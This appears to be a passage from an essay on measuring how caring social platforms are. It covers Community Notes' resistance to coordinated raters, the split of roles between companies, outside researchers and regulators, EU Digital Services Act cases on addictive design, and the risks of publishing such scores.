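Faking agreement is harder than blocking it, but Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, calculated that a coordinated group could fake it for up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes if the core formula were the only defence. X has since added a check that combines several of the remedies above. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a second score from those ratings alone, and withholds a note if its two scores differ too much. So far, the check is supported only by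 a calculation of how much harder it would make an attack.

For a care score, bridging suits questions that concern the whole group, such as whether a post about parking is fair to both sides. It suits Ruth's supper less well, because dog owners and cyclists might all agree that a reply to her was kind, but only Ruth knows whether it helped. Even on a platform as large as X, the method reaches no verdict on 88% of notes, so it would have very little data to use on one street.

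### Who should hold the score?

A company is in the best position to measure care because it can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and survey both them and users whose feeds stayed the same. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. Facebook and OpenAI both received warnings from their own staff or testers, but gave other measures more weight.

Outside researchers have no product to protect, and the Neely index shows that they can survey users without a platform's permission. They could also include people who have recently left the platform. But they can't randomise a company's feed, so they have trouble separating the algorithm's effect from everything else that affects the answers. They also depend on funding, and a panel drawn from the general population includes few users of any small app.

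A regulator can demand data and punish a company that refuses, but it works slowly and needs definitions that will hold up in court. "Care" would be difficult to define that way, and a government that scored platforms on it might be tempted to reward those that treated the government favourably.

It seems best to divide the work. The company would run the experiments, an outside body would choose whom to survey and keep the answers, and a regulator would make sure the company cooperated. The outside body could then report a fall in the score without asking the company's permission. This arrangement would still fail if the company paid the outside body and could easily replace it.

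### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already includes parts of this arrangement. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks from their recommenders and service design. The assessment must cover harm to fundamental rights, elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

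They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study these risks, but the Act doesn't entitle them to change anybody's feed. In December 2025, the Commission imposed the first fine under the Act on X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law* puts the fine at £104 million.

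The Act does not require a score for care, sharing or collaboration. It deals with harm, and a platform could avoid every harm on the list without supporting any of these qualities. The area it covers that is closest to this subject is addictive design, where the Commission has opened several cases.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender broke the Act. Computer Weekly reports that the Commission considered TikTok's risk assessment inadequate and its screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok, which could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to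 Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Later that month, the Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein over points and similar rewards for activity (Isola (2026), *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). In July it preliminarily found against Facebook and Instagram, citing infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson (2026), *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). On 6 November it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok, this time because the "For You" feed can keep showing people similar content about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Companies can contest preliminary findings, and by early November 2026 the Commission did not appear to have made a final decision in any of these cases.

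Isola notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, and argues that it arises from the whole combination of features, data and algorithms. That makes a list of banned features easy to get around. A survey could help by measuring, for example, what share of users stayed longer last night than they had wanted to. TikTok would get credit on a checklist for having screen-time tools, whereas a survey could show whether those tools worked.

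A large fine would also give a company a reason to manipulate the survey answers. It might reduce the number by asking people the next morning, when they have forgotten the night before, or by persuading them that they had meant to stay. An outside body would have to control the survey's wording and timing.

### Should anyone publish the score?

People can't choose a more caring app if they don't know which one it is. Published scores would also let journalists and rival companies check a firm's claims, and give the firm's own staff evidence to cite in an argument. Openness has improved Community Notes. X publishes the code and the ratings, which allowed Truong and colleagues to test the algorithm and Selvam and colleagues to find a weakness and help fix it.

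The same information helps people who want to cheat. Burke and colleagues write that recommenders' operators are wary of telling content providers too much, and that how to share results without encouraging providers to game the system is an open research question. A league table creates pressure even without cheating, because companies will advertise small leads that may not reflect real differences. With 300 ratings each and a rater variance of 1.2, the margin of error on the difference between two apps is about 0.18 points, so an app on 3.9 may be no better than one on 3.8.

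Secrecy gives a score only limited protection. By 2018, publishers and political parties had worked out that posts that started arguments spread widely on Facebook, just by watching which of their own posts succeeded. The public did not learn how many points Facebook gave comments and reshares until documents leaked in 2021.

Random selection protects better because it works even when everyone knows the rules. Suppose 50 people in a neighbourhood app with 10,000 members agree to praise a friend's replies. If 100 other members vote in an open poll, the 50 make up a third of the voters. If the app instead surveys 100 members at random, the sample will include an average of 0.5 people from the group.

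The app could therefore publish its questions, sampling method, averages and margins of error after each survey. It would withhold panel members' names, and any reserve question until that question was retired. The case for publishing individual helpers' scores is weaker, because a neighbour who brought cold soup has more to lose from a public score than a company does, and Ruth has more reason to be polite when rating a neighbour.
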